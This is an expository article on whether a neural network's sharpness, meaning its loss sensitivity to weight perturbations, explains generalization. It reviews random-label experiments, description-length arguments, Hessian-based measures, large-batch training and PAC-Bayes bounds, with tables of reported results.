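# Sharpness as a complexity measure for neural networks: what sensitivity to weight perturbations does and does not tell us

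## What would it mean for a trained network to be simple?

The sharpness of a neural network is how much its training loss rises when its weights change slightly. A network whose loss barely rises is flat. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that flat networks are simple in some useful sense, and that this simplicity explains why very large networks predict well on data outside their training set. This is still an open question, and the answer depends largely on what "simple" can mean for a function with millions of weights.

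A network that classifies images passes pixel values through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and sums the results. The network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. In a ReLU network, the kind most of the theory concerns, each intermediate sum passes through a function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the training loss, an average penalty for bad scores over a fixed set of labelled examples. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small batch of those examples.

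The training error is the share of training examples that the network misclassifies. Users care about its error on new examples from the same source, which researchers estimate with a test set kept out of training. The difference between test error and training error is the generalization gap. This gap can be large. For example, a program that only stores the training examples with their labels makes no training errors but does no better than guessing on new examples.

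Classical learning theory controls the gap by counting. Take one network, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its training error on m examples is an average over m independent trials, so it probably lies close to the expected error on new examples. Training breaks this reasoning, because it picks the network after the examples are in, and among enough candidates some will fit by luck. A guarantee therefore has to cover every candidate at once. For N candidates, Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, derives that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

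expected error ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

If a computer stores each of p weights in b bits, there are at most 2^(bp) different networks, so ln N is at most about 0.69 × b × p. The penalty therefore depends on the number of weights per training example. With 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 examples, it is about 4.8 at one bit per weight and about 27 at 32 bits. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is correct but rules nothing out. The VC dimension is a more refined count: the size of the largest set of examples that the architecture can label in every possible way. Using it does not solve the problem, because the best bounds on it for ReLU networks grow roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers.

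SGD might only ever reach a small, well-behaved part of the possible weight settings, in which case far fewer than N candidates would matter.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested that possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and replaced all the training labels with random ones. Then they trained the same architectures with the same training settings. Because random labels have no relation to the images, no classifier trained on them can be expected to exceed 10% accuracy on the test images. The networks still fitted the training labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor.

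| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

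The fit is not perfect in every row. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Zhang and colleagues had not retuned the training for the new labels, so higher accuracy is probably possible.

The small Inception network's generalization gap rises from about 14 percentage points to about 90 when only the labels change. The number of weights and every other quantity that depends only on the architecture stay the same, so none of them can explain the difference. The weight count also fails to rank the four networks trained on true labels by generalization gap. The largest has a gap of nearly 48 points, more than three times that of the small Inception network.

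The experiment also rules out the idea that SGD reaches only a few well-behaved functions. If it did, training error would reliably predict test error, and networks trained on random labels would have had high training error. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, but test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted, toward the 90% expected from random guessing. The networks had evidently learned the remaining signal and memorized the rest.

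Explicit regularization, meaning additions to training meant to restrain the network, mattered less than many had assumed. The small Inception network reached 89.05% test accuracy when trained with random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 85.75% when trained with neither. Inception and the fully connected networks could still fit random labels with weight decay, though Alexnet failed to converge on them.

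A network need not be especially large to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n examples with d input values each. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

None of this contradicts classical theory. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the theorems require a limited class of candidates for a guarantee that holds for any source of data. They do not imply that a network from a huge class must predict badly. But the theory does not explain why so many such networks predict well. Zhang and colleagues republished their work in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, and *From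 Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) still lists this question among the organizing questions of deep learning theory.

### Three tests for a complexity measure

If the same architecture can produce both a network that predicts well and one that has memorized noise, the difference must lie in the weights that training found. A complexity measure assigns each trained network a non-negative number, possibly using the training set. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) describes how such a measure could explain generalization when the number of weights cannot. The collection of networks whose complexity lies below a chosen threshold may have a modest capacity (roughly, the number of random labels it can fit), even though the whole collection has an enormous one. If training tends to find networks in the smaller collection, and those networks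 can fit real data well, the gap between training and test error will be small.

So we need a proof that a low score on the measure is sufficient for generalization, and measurements showing that networks trained in practice score low. Neyshabur and colleagues then name three observations that a good measure should help explain, each of which can be used to test a proposed measure.

The random-label test follows from the experiment above. A network trained on true labels should have much lower complexity than the same architecture trained on random ones. Neyshabur and colleagues also predict how complexity should grow with the amount of data. Each additional random label is a separate fact to store, so complexity should grow almost in proportion to the number of examples. With true labels it should grow only a little, since a network that has captured the real relation between image and label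 already gets most new examples right.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Neyshabur and colleagues found that a network with 32 hidden units could already fit the training data, yet wider networks had lower test error, even without explicit regularization. To pass the width test, a complexity measure should therefore fall as the network widens, even though the number of weights rises. Other learning methods show the same pattern in test error, known as double descent, in which the error first falls and then rises as capacity approaches the point of a perfect fit, and falls again beyond that point.

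The ranking test applies to networks of one architecture that all fit the same training set without error. These networks can still differ in test error, because different starting weights, step sizes or batch sizes can lead training to different solutions. A complexity measure should rank the networks with higher test error as more complex. This is the most practical of the tests, since a measure that passed it would help an engineer choose between two networks that fit the training data equally well.

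Intuitively appealing measures of simplicity can fail these tests. In linear models, SGD started from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) among those that fit the training data perfectly, which looks like a preference for simplicity. But when Zhang and colleagues fitted such a model to MNIST, filtering the images beforehand raised the norm from about 220 to 390 while test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. Filtering changes the inputs as well as the solution, so this is a harsher test than comparing models with the same architecture.

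Even if a measure passed all three tests, a network could predict well without being simple by that measure. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) shows that neither low complexity nor a flat minimum is necessary for a small generalization gap on a given problem, although either can be sufficient. A sharp network that predicts well therefore doesn't contradict a theorem about flat ones, but flatness can't explain that network's success.

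### Counting the bits in the weights

Sharpness is one of several candidate complexity measures, and on its own it does not reliably pass the random-label test. The reason for considering it comes from the theory of data compression and predates the tests.

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) describes a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs, though only the sender has the correct outputs. To transmit the outputs, the sender trains a network of an agreed architecture, then sends its weights and a correction for every example on which the network is off. The receiver runs the network and applies the corrections to recover the exact outputs. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that makes the whole message, weights plus corrections, shortest. A network that has found a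 real regularity shortens the message because a few bits of weights replace many corrections. Memorizing the outputs doesn't shorten it, because the information in the corrections just moves into the weights.

A label drawn at random from ten classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information, so 50,000 such labels carry about 166,000 bits, and no code can transmit them in fewer on average. The weights of a network that reproduces them all without corrections must contain at least that much information. True labels don't impose this minimum, because they depend on the images. Hinton and van Camp's condition for good generalization is that the weights contain much less information than the training outputs.

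The number of bits needed to send a weight depends on how precisely the receiver has to know it. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and the network still works if the weight is off by up to 0.25 either way. Then the sender can divide the range into four intervals of length 0.5 and use 2 bits to name the one containing the weight. The receiver uses that interval's midpoint. If the weight can be off by only 0.001, there are 1,000 intervals of length 0.002, and naming one takes about 10 bits. In general, a tolerance of t either way requires log₂(1/t) bits.

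Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, defined flatness using this count. They draw a box around a weight setting with acceptably small training error. The box has one dimension for each weight, and the error must stay acceptable everywhere inside it, even when all the weights are off at once. This is a stronger requirement than tolerating changes to one weight at a time. The description length is the sum of −log t over the weights, where t is half the length of the box in each weight's direction. A large box means a flat minimum and a short description, while a sharp minimum requires the sender to specify the weights to many digits.

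At 2 bits each, the weights of the small Inception network would take 3.3 million bits to describe, some twenty times the information in 50,000 random labels. A description shorter than the labels would have to average less than a tenth of a bit per weight, which means most of the weights must be free to take almost any value in their range. That seems implausible if each weight is described separately, but practical codes don't have to do this. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports experiments in which deep networks compressed their training data even when the description of the weights was counted.

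Hinton and van Camp replaced rounding with a smoother way of counting bits, which matters for later theory. The sender adds as much random noise to each weight as the network can tolerate. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a distribution of likely weight values, the prior. The sender draws a precise value from the noisy weight and transmits it with a code based on the prior, which seems to take many bits. But once the receiver has the outputs, he can rerun the training, recover the noise distribution, and read off the random bits that the sender used in the draw. Those bits needed no extra transmission, so we subtract them from the message length. The net description length of the weight equals the KL divergence between the noisy weight and the prior, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. More noise shortens the description of the weight but lengthens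 the corrections, and training can look for the best balance.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also tested whether searching for large boxes improves predictions. On an artificial task with 200 noisy training points, where no method can get below 9.27% error, ten ordinarily trained networks ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that minimum. Ten networks with the same starting weights, but also trained to enlarge the box, ended between 0.00 and 0.25 points above it. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the method also switched off all but one of the hidden units, and a network that small might have done as well without being trained for flatness.

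The argument assumes the principle that short descriptions go with good predictions, but the sender and receiver story does not by itself bound test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that a single model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so changing the encoding can make a simple model complex. They also object that theorems linking description length to test error work only relative to a prior chosen in advance. The bit count above depends on the encoding too, since specifying a weight to within 0.25 takes 2 bits if the agreed range runs from −1 to 1, but 4 bits if it runs from −4 to 4.

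## How is sensitivity to weight changes turned into a number?

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber fixed an acceptable training error and asked how far the weights could move before the network exceeded it. Most later definitions instead fix the size of the weight change and measure how far the training loss rises. Let w be the list of all p weights of a trained network, L(w) its training loss, and v a perturbation, which is a list of p small numbers to add to the weights. These definitions differ in how large v may be and in whether they use the largest or the average rise in loss, L(w + v) − L(w).

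### The largest rise and the average rise

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, took the largest. They let each weight wᵢ move by at most α(|wᵢ| + 1), where α is a small number such as 0.001, and define

worst-case sharpness = 100 × (max L(w + v) − L(w)) / (1 + L(w)), with the maximum over all v such that |vᵢ| ≤ α(|wᵢ| + 1).

Each weight w may move by up to α(|w| + 1), so large weights can move further than small ones, and the added 1 lets a weight of exactly zero move too. Most weights in a trained network are much smaller than 1, so the added 1 usually dominates. With α = 0.001, a weight of 0.05 may move by up to 0.00105, and a weight of zero by up to 0.001. The denominator matters little when the training loss is close to zero, and Neyshabur and colleagues leave it out.

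Nobody can find this maximum exactly among millions of weights, so researchers approximate it with gradient ascent. The procedure takes a step in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves any weight that has left its permitted range back to the edge, and repeats. The value it finds can be lower than the true maximum but not higher. Keskar and colleagues used a faster related method, L-BFGS-B, which also estimates curvature from its past steps, and stopped it after ten iterations to save computation. They also worried that a high value might come from a few unusual directions, so they repeated the search within random subspaces of 100 dimensions.

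Neyshabur and colleagues prefer an average, because it appears directly in the theorems that link sharpness to test error:

expected sharpness = E[L(w + v)] − L(w), where each vᵢ is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ².

Here E stands for the average over the noise. Monte Carlo sampling estimates it by adding random noise to all the weights at once, measuring the noisy network's loss, and averaging that loss over many independent draws. This needs no search, and more draws make the estimate as accurate as one likes.

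Sharpness measured with random perturbations can differ greatly from worst-case sharpness, even when the perturbations have similar sizes. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* relates the two using a standard bound on Gaussian noise. For the 1,649,402 weights of the small Inception network, the bound implies that with 99% probability no weight moves by more than about 6.2σ, so a box of that half-width contains almost all the noise. But random noise is spread over every direction, while the worst-case perturbation is concentrated in the directions where the loss rises fastest. Keskar and colleagues found that even around their sharpest solutions, the loss rose steeply only within a subspace with about 5% of the dimensions and stayed fairly flat in most other directions.

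### Curvature

For very small perturbations, both versions depend on the Hessian H, the p-by-p matrix whose entry Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. If gᵢ is the first derivative with respect to wᵢ, a Taylor expansion gives

L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ.

Now average over the noise. Each vᵢ has mean zero, so the gᵢ terms vanish. The noise on different weights is independent, so vᵢvⱼ averages to zero when i and j differ, and to σ² when they are the same. Only the diagonal of the Hessian survives:

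expected sharpness ≈ (σ²/2) × (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + Hₚₚ) = (σ²/2) × tr H.

The sum of the diagonal entries is the trace, tr H. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation and shows that the error shrinks faster than σ² as the noise gets smaller.

The worst-case rise in loss depends on λ, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. At a minimum the first derivatives are zero, so the largest rise among all perturbations of length r is about ½r²λ. Keskar's measure uses a box instead of a ball of radius r, but for small α it is also closely related to λ.

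Suppose one network with 101 weights has curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in each of the other hundred, while a second has curvature 1 in all 101. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of these curvatures, is 101 for both networks, so noise with σ = 0.1 raises either loss by about 0.5 on average. A worst-case perturbation of length 0.1 raises the first loss by 0.5 and the second by 0.005. Whether the second network counts as flatter therefore depends on the measure.

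The Hessian H of the small Inception network would have about 2.7 trillion entries, too many to compute and store. But software can multiply H by any vector without forming the matrix, using about as much computation as a few gradients. Hutchinson's estimator of the trace draws a random vector z whose entries are +1 or −1, computes Hz, and then computes the sum Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ. The terms with i ≠ j average to zero and zᵢ² is always 1, so averaging this sum over several random vectors approximates the trace.

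Lanczos iteration finds the largest eigenvalue. It repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by H, which stretches the vector most along the directions of greatest curvature. It makes the successive vectors perpendicular to one another, restricts H to the small subspace they span, and solves the eigenvalue problem there. Cheng and colleagues use both methods.

### Perturbations of a definite size

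These formulas describe the loss only very close to w. If the loss were exactly quadratic around a minimum, halving all the permitted weight changes would cut the largest rise in loss to a quarter. Keskar and colleagues report sharpness for six networks, each trained in two ways, at α = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. In these twelve cases, sharpness in the larger box is 1.5 to 5.3 times that in the smaller one. Their incomplete search may explain some of the spread, but a quadratic approximation looks doubtful even at this scale.

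Finite-scale measures keep the form of the trace and the top eigenvalue but use actual losses at a chosen distance:

finite-scale trace = E[L(w + σu) − L(w)] / σ², with u standard Gaussian noise;

finite-scale top eigenvalue = max [L(w + σu) + L(w − σu) − 2L(w)] / σ², over all u of length 1.

As σ shrinks, the first formula tends to half the trace of the Hessian and the second to its largest eigenvalue. The second formula adds the losses at two opposite points so that the first-derivative terms cancel. This helps because training rarely stops at an exact minimum. Cheng and colleagues estimate the first by Monte Carlo sampling. For the second, they try several directions, improve them by gradient ascent, and keep the largest value. Their versions also scale the perturbation of each weight by the weight's magnitude. They find that the choice of σ usually affects predictions of the generalization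 gap more than the choice between trace and eigenvalue.

### The largest tolerable noise

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) returns to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's approach of fixing an acceptable drop in performance and measuring how much the weights can change before exceeding it. It finds the largest standard deviation σ at which Gaussian noise added to the weights lowers training accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points. It then measures sharpness as 1/σ², so networks that tolerate less noise score higher.

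A binary search finds σ. It starts with a range that must contain the answer and tests the midpoint by averaging training accuracy over several draws of noise. If accuracy falls too far, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. This works only if more noise lowers accuracy further, which held for almost all the networks in the study.

The worst-case counterpart is 1/α², where α is the furthest every weight can be allowed to move without any combination of movements lowering accuracy by more than 10 points. Each step of the binary search now uses gradient ascent to look for the most damaging combination. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the ascent raises the cross-entropy instead, which is the average of −ln q over the training examples, where q is the probability the network gives the correct class. The gradient is almost zero at the end of training,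 so the ascent starts from a slightly randomized copy of the weights.

This measure, 1/σ², is roughly proportional to the trace when the loss is roughly quadratic. If the limit is a rise of c in the loss, then σ² × tr H / 2 = c, so 1/σ² = tr H / (2c). *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (2022) limits the rise in loss to 0.1. A limit on accuracy has the advantage of meaning the same thing whether a network's scores are large or small. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) also uses a limit on accuracy, both with equal noise on all weights and with noise proportional to each weight's magnitude.

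### From the loss to the outputs and the inputs

Sharpness measures how sensitive the training loss is to weight changes, but a user cares about the function the network computes. Under certain conditions, the Hessian trace directly measures how sensitive that function is.

Take a network with one output f(x; w) and the squared loss ½(f − y)² on an example with input x and correct output y. Differentiating twice with respect to the weights gives two terms:

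Hessian for one example = ∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y) ∇²f.

Here ∇f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, and ∇f ∇fᵀ, its outer product with itself, is the matrix of all products of two such derivatives. If the network fits the example perfectly, f − y is zero and the second term disappears. The diagonal of ∇f ∇fᵀ contains the squared derivatives, so with n training examples, all fitted perfectly,

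tr H = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. A network with several outputs adds up the same quantity for each. Small Gaussian noise in the weights changes the output by an amount whose average square is σ² × tr H, and half of that is the expected rise in the loss, in agreement with the Taylor expansion. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, use this identity and also bound the error when the fit is only approximate.

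For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the second derivative with respect to a class's score is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of that class. This is 0.09 when q is 0.9 and about 0.001 when q is 0.999. As Chen and colleagues point out, the Hessian therefore vanishes as the loss approaches zero, and its trace no longer distinguishes one solution from another. A network may look flat just because it has trained for longer. The 2019 comparison of generalization measures reduced this problem by stopping every network at about the same cross-entropy, 0.01.

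Sensitivity to weights also limits sensitivity to inputs. The argument comes from *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021), and it works because a change in the first layer's weights can imitate any change in the input. Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights, so that the layer computes Wx. If the input changes to x + δ, the result changes by Wδ. Leaving the input alone and adding the matrix Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to W has exactly the same effect, since xᵀx = ‖x‖². The size of this weight change is at most ‖W‖‖δ‖/‖x‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. It follows that

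‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖∇_W f‖,

where ∇ₓf lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the input values, and ∇_W f those with respect to the first-layer weights. The first-layer derivatives are only some of those that make up the trace. Squaring and averaging over the training examples therefore gives, for a perfect fit with squared loss,

average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W‖² / smallest ‖xᵢ‖²) × tr H.

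A flat network therefore cannot be highly sensitive to small changes in its training inputs, unless ‖W‖ is large or some input is close to zero. A sharp network may still be insensitive to its inputs, because the inequality only gives an upper bound on sensitivity. Chen and colleagues add that the factor multiplying the trace varies so much between networks that the bound can rise while input sensitivity falls. They replaced the smallest input norm with an average and applied the argument to every layer instead of only the first. The resulting bound correlated positively with measured sensitivity in all their experiments.

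Input sensitivity can also serve as a complexity measure. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) computed the derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the input pixels, at test images, for thousands of fully connected networks. Networks trained on the full training set at every step were more sensitive and generalized worse than those trained on small batches. Keskar and colleagues had reported a similar effect for sensitivity to weight changes two years earlier.

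### Large and small batches

Training with large batches lets many processors share the work of each step, but practitioners had noticed that it tends to produce networks with lower test accuracy. In September 2016, Keskar and colleagues proposed sharpness as the reason, which revived interest in an idea then almost twenty years old.

They trained six networks with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. They used small batches of 256 examples and large batches of 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They trained each network from five random starting points until its loss stopped improving. The data included TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings, and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case. The table gives average test accuracy and worst-case sharpness at α = 0.001.

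| Network and data | Test accuracy: small / large batch | Sharpness: small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% / 97.81% | 1.23 / 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% / 59.45% | 1.39 / 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% / 77.26% | 28.58 / 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% / 87.26% | 8.68 / 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% / 46.45% | 29.85 / 258.75 |
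| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% / 57.81% | 12.83 / 421.84 |

In all six cases, the large-batch network is less accurate and 9 to 220 times sharper. On MNIST, a sharpness of 205 means that moving each weight by about 0.001 can raise the loss by roughly 2. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so this change can undo almost everything that training achieved. The searches in random 100-dimensional subspaces gave lower values but the same ordering.

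The size of an increase in sharpness is a poor predictor of how much accuracy drops. On MNIST, sharpness rises by a factor of about 170 and accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points. For the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rises by a factor of only 9, but accuracy falls by 3.1 points.

Keskar and colleagues attributed the pattern to noise. A small batch gives a rough estimate of the gradient, and the resulting random movements push the weights out of narrow valleys but not wide ones. To test this, they trained a network with small batches for 100 passes through the data, saved a copy after each pass, and started large-batch training from each copy. Copies from the first few passes led to sharp solutions with poor accuracy, while later copies led to flatter and more accurate ones, apparently because small-batch training had already reached a wide valley.

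*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* formalizes this explanation. Near a minimum, in a direction with curvature λ, plain gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ at each step. If λ exceeds 2/η, the distance grows. Noise from small batches makes it even harder to stay near the minimum, so SGD can settle only at minima that meet a stricter condition.

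None of this shows that sharpness causes the loss of accuracy, and some of Keskar's own results count against that explanation. He tried keeping each update close to the current weights while making fuller use of the batch. On MNIST this raised the accuracy of large-batch training to 98.12%, slightly above the small-batch figure, but sharpness rose from 205 to 232. Training the deep CIFAR-10 network on randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored images also closed the accuracy gap. The large-batch network reached 90.26%, against 89.82% for small batches with the same images, yet its sharpness was still 469.

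*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) offered a different explanation, that large-batch training makes too few updates. One pass through CIFAR-10 takes about 195 updates with batches of 256 but only 10 with batches of 5,000. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting the number of updates can remove the accuracy gap completely. Keskar's networks had trained until the loss stopped improving, so extra updates would have to help in some way that doesn't show up in the training loss. They may let the weights move further from their starting points. Keskar's small-batch solutions were 3 to 10 times as far from theirs as the large-batch solutions were.

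The survey also describes training on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. The method raises the step size in proportion to the batch size and begins with a period of smaller steps. Those batches were less than 1% of the training set, though, so this is a milder test than Keskar's, which used 10%.

Batch size still matters when all networks reach the same training loss. Among the more than 2,000 CIFAR-10 networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, those trained with batches of 32 tended to have smaller generalization gaps than otherwise identical ones trained with batches of 64 or 128. For networks that differed only in batch size, the agreement between ranking by batch size and ranking by gap was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A worst-case sharpness measure close to Keskar's reached 0.57, so it captured much of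 the batch-size effect but predicted the gap less well than batch size itself.

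## What guarantee links low sensitivity to low test error?

Keskar's comparisons don't show whether a flat network has to predict well or only tends to. The relevant theorem comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester introduced in 1998. It gives an upper bound on the error of a network with random noise added to its weights, and expected sharpness is one term in that bound.

### A prior and a noisy network

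The counting argument splits the permitted failure probability δ equally among N candidates, which produces the term ln N. The split can instead be unequal, with candidate h getting the share P(h) × δ. Here P is a probability distribution over the candidates, called the prior, and it must not depend on the training data. Then ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln N, so the guarantee is tighter for candidates with higher prior probability.

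This does not work with continuous weights, because a smooth prior gives every exact weight setting zero probability, which makes ln(1/P(h)) infinite. A region around the setting does have some probability, so PAC-Bayes uses a randomized network, which adds fresh noise v to the trained weights w at every prediction. The KL divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and the prior replaces ln(1/P(h)). Hinton and van Camp used the same quantity as the description length of a noisy weight.

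For the proof, assume that the examples are independent and that the loss lies between 0 and 1, as an error rate does. For each weight setting, let d be its expected loss on new examples minus its training loss.

1. For a weight setting fixed in advance, d is probably small. More precisely, the average of exp(2m × d²) over all possible training sets of m examples is at most 2√m.
2. Since the prior does not depend on the data, the same limit holds when we also average over weight settings drawn from the prior. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ our training set is one for which the average over the prior is at most 2√m/δ.
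3. For any distributions Q and P and any function g, the average of g under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(g) under P. Let Q be the distribution of the noisy weights and g = 2m × d². Then 2m times the average of d² is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ).
4. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the average of d is at most √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

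The third step holds for every Q at once, so training may choose w and the noise after seeing the data. Only the prior has to come first. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state the theorem in this form. Neyshabur and colleagues use a version with larger constants and split it into three terms:

E[expected loss of w + v] ≤ L(w) + (E[L(w + v)] − L(w)) + 4√( (KL(w + v‖P) + ln(2m/δ)) / m ).

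The first term on the right is the training loss, the second is the expected sharpness, and the third is a penalty for distance from the prior.

### The right amount of noise

Let the prior be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let the noise have the same σ. Each weight then contributes wᵢ²/(2σ²) to the KL divergence. The sum is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights, and it contains no count of the weights. The penalty becomes

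4√( (‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ)) / m ).

For a network with norm 10, trained on 50,000 examples, with δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 14.5. With σ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 5,000 and the penalty is 1.27, which makes the bound useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. With σ = 0.5, the KL divergence is 200 and the penalty falls to 0.26.

More noise lowers the penalty but raises the expected sharpness, which grows more slowly when the network is flatter. Suppose the training loss is zero and the quadratic approximation holds, so that expected sharpness is σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian. The table gives the σ that minimizes the sum of the expected sharpness and the penalty for three values of the trace.

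| Trace of the Hessian | Best σ | Expected sharpness | Penalty | Limit on the noisy network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 1.15 | 1.76 |

Flatness improves the guarantee by allowing more noise in the weights, but flatness alone guarantees nothing. A second network with the same expected sharpness at σ = 0.5 but a norm of 100 would have a penalty of 2.53. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that sharpness has to be judged together with the norm.

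The penalty also depends on the constants. At σ = 0.1, it is 0.22 in the form that Bazinet and colleagues use, instead of 1.27. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that their way of combining the two terms is not tight, and use it to compare networks rather than to predict error rates.

### A bound that rules something out

A bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is 1 or more. In March 2017, Dziugaite and Roy reported what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples, in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. John Langford and Rich Caruana had computed PAC-Bayes bounds in 2001 for networks with two hidden units by measuring how far each weight could move by itself before the training error rose. This method doesn't work for large networks, where most single weights have almost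 no effect.

Dziugaite and Roy instead searched for the best noise by gradient descent. They first used SGD to train fully connected ReLU networks on 55,000 MNIST images, with the task of telling the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Then they gave each weight its own noise variance and minimized the bound itself for 200,000 steps, adjusting the weights, the variances and the variance of the prior. Weights that matter little to the training loss end up with more noise. (The steps used a smooth substitute for the error rate.)

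The prior's variance cannot depend on the data, so Dziugaite and Roy restricted it to a grid of values fixed in advance and divided δ among them, which adds very little to the bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, so the penalty depends on the distance from those weights rather than from zero. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's function unchanged, so many weight settings, scattered far apart, compute the same function. The random initialization is already closer to some of these settings than to others, and it does not depend on the data. Dziugaite and Roy found that centring the prior there gave much better bounds than centring it on zero.

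They also used a tighter form of the theorem than the one with the square root. It limits the KL divergence between the noisy network's training error and its true error, treating each as a biased coin's probability of heads. For the network with one layer of 600 hidden units, the limit is roughly 5,144/55,000, or 0.094. With a noisy training error of 0.028, the largest true error within that limit is 0.161. Neyshabur's formula would give about 1.25 for the same network.

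| Hidden layers | Weights | Labels | Test error, trained network | Test error, noisy network | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | true | 0.018 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | true | 0.018 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | true | 0.015 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | true | 0.016 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | true | 0.015 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
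| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | true | 0.013 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| 1 × 600 | 472,000 | random | 0.508 | 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 |

With true labels, every bound is well below 0.5, the error rate of guessing. With random labels, the KL divergence for the same architecture is 39 times as large and the bound is vacuous, so the bound passes the random-label test. It does worse on the width test, because going from 300 to 1,200 units per layer raises it from 0.170 to 0.223 while test error stays at about 0.015.

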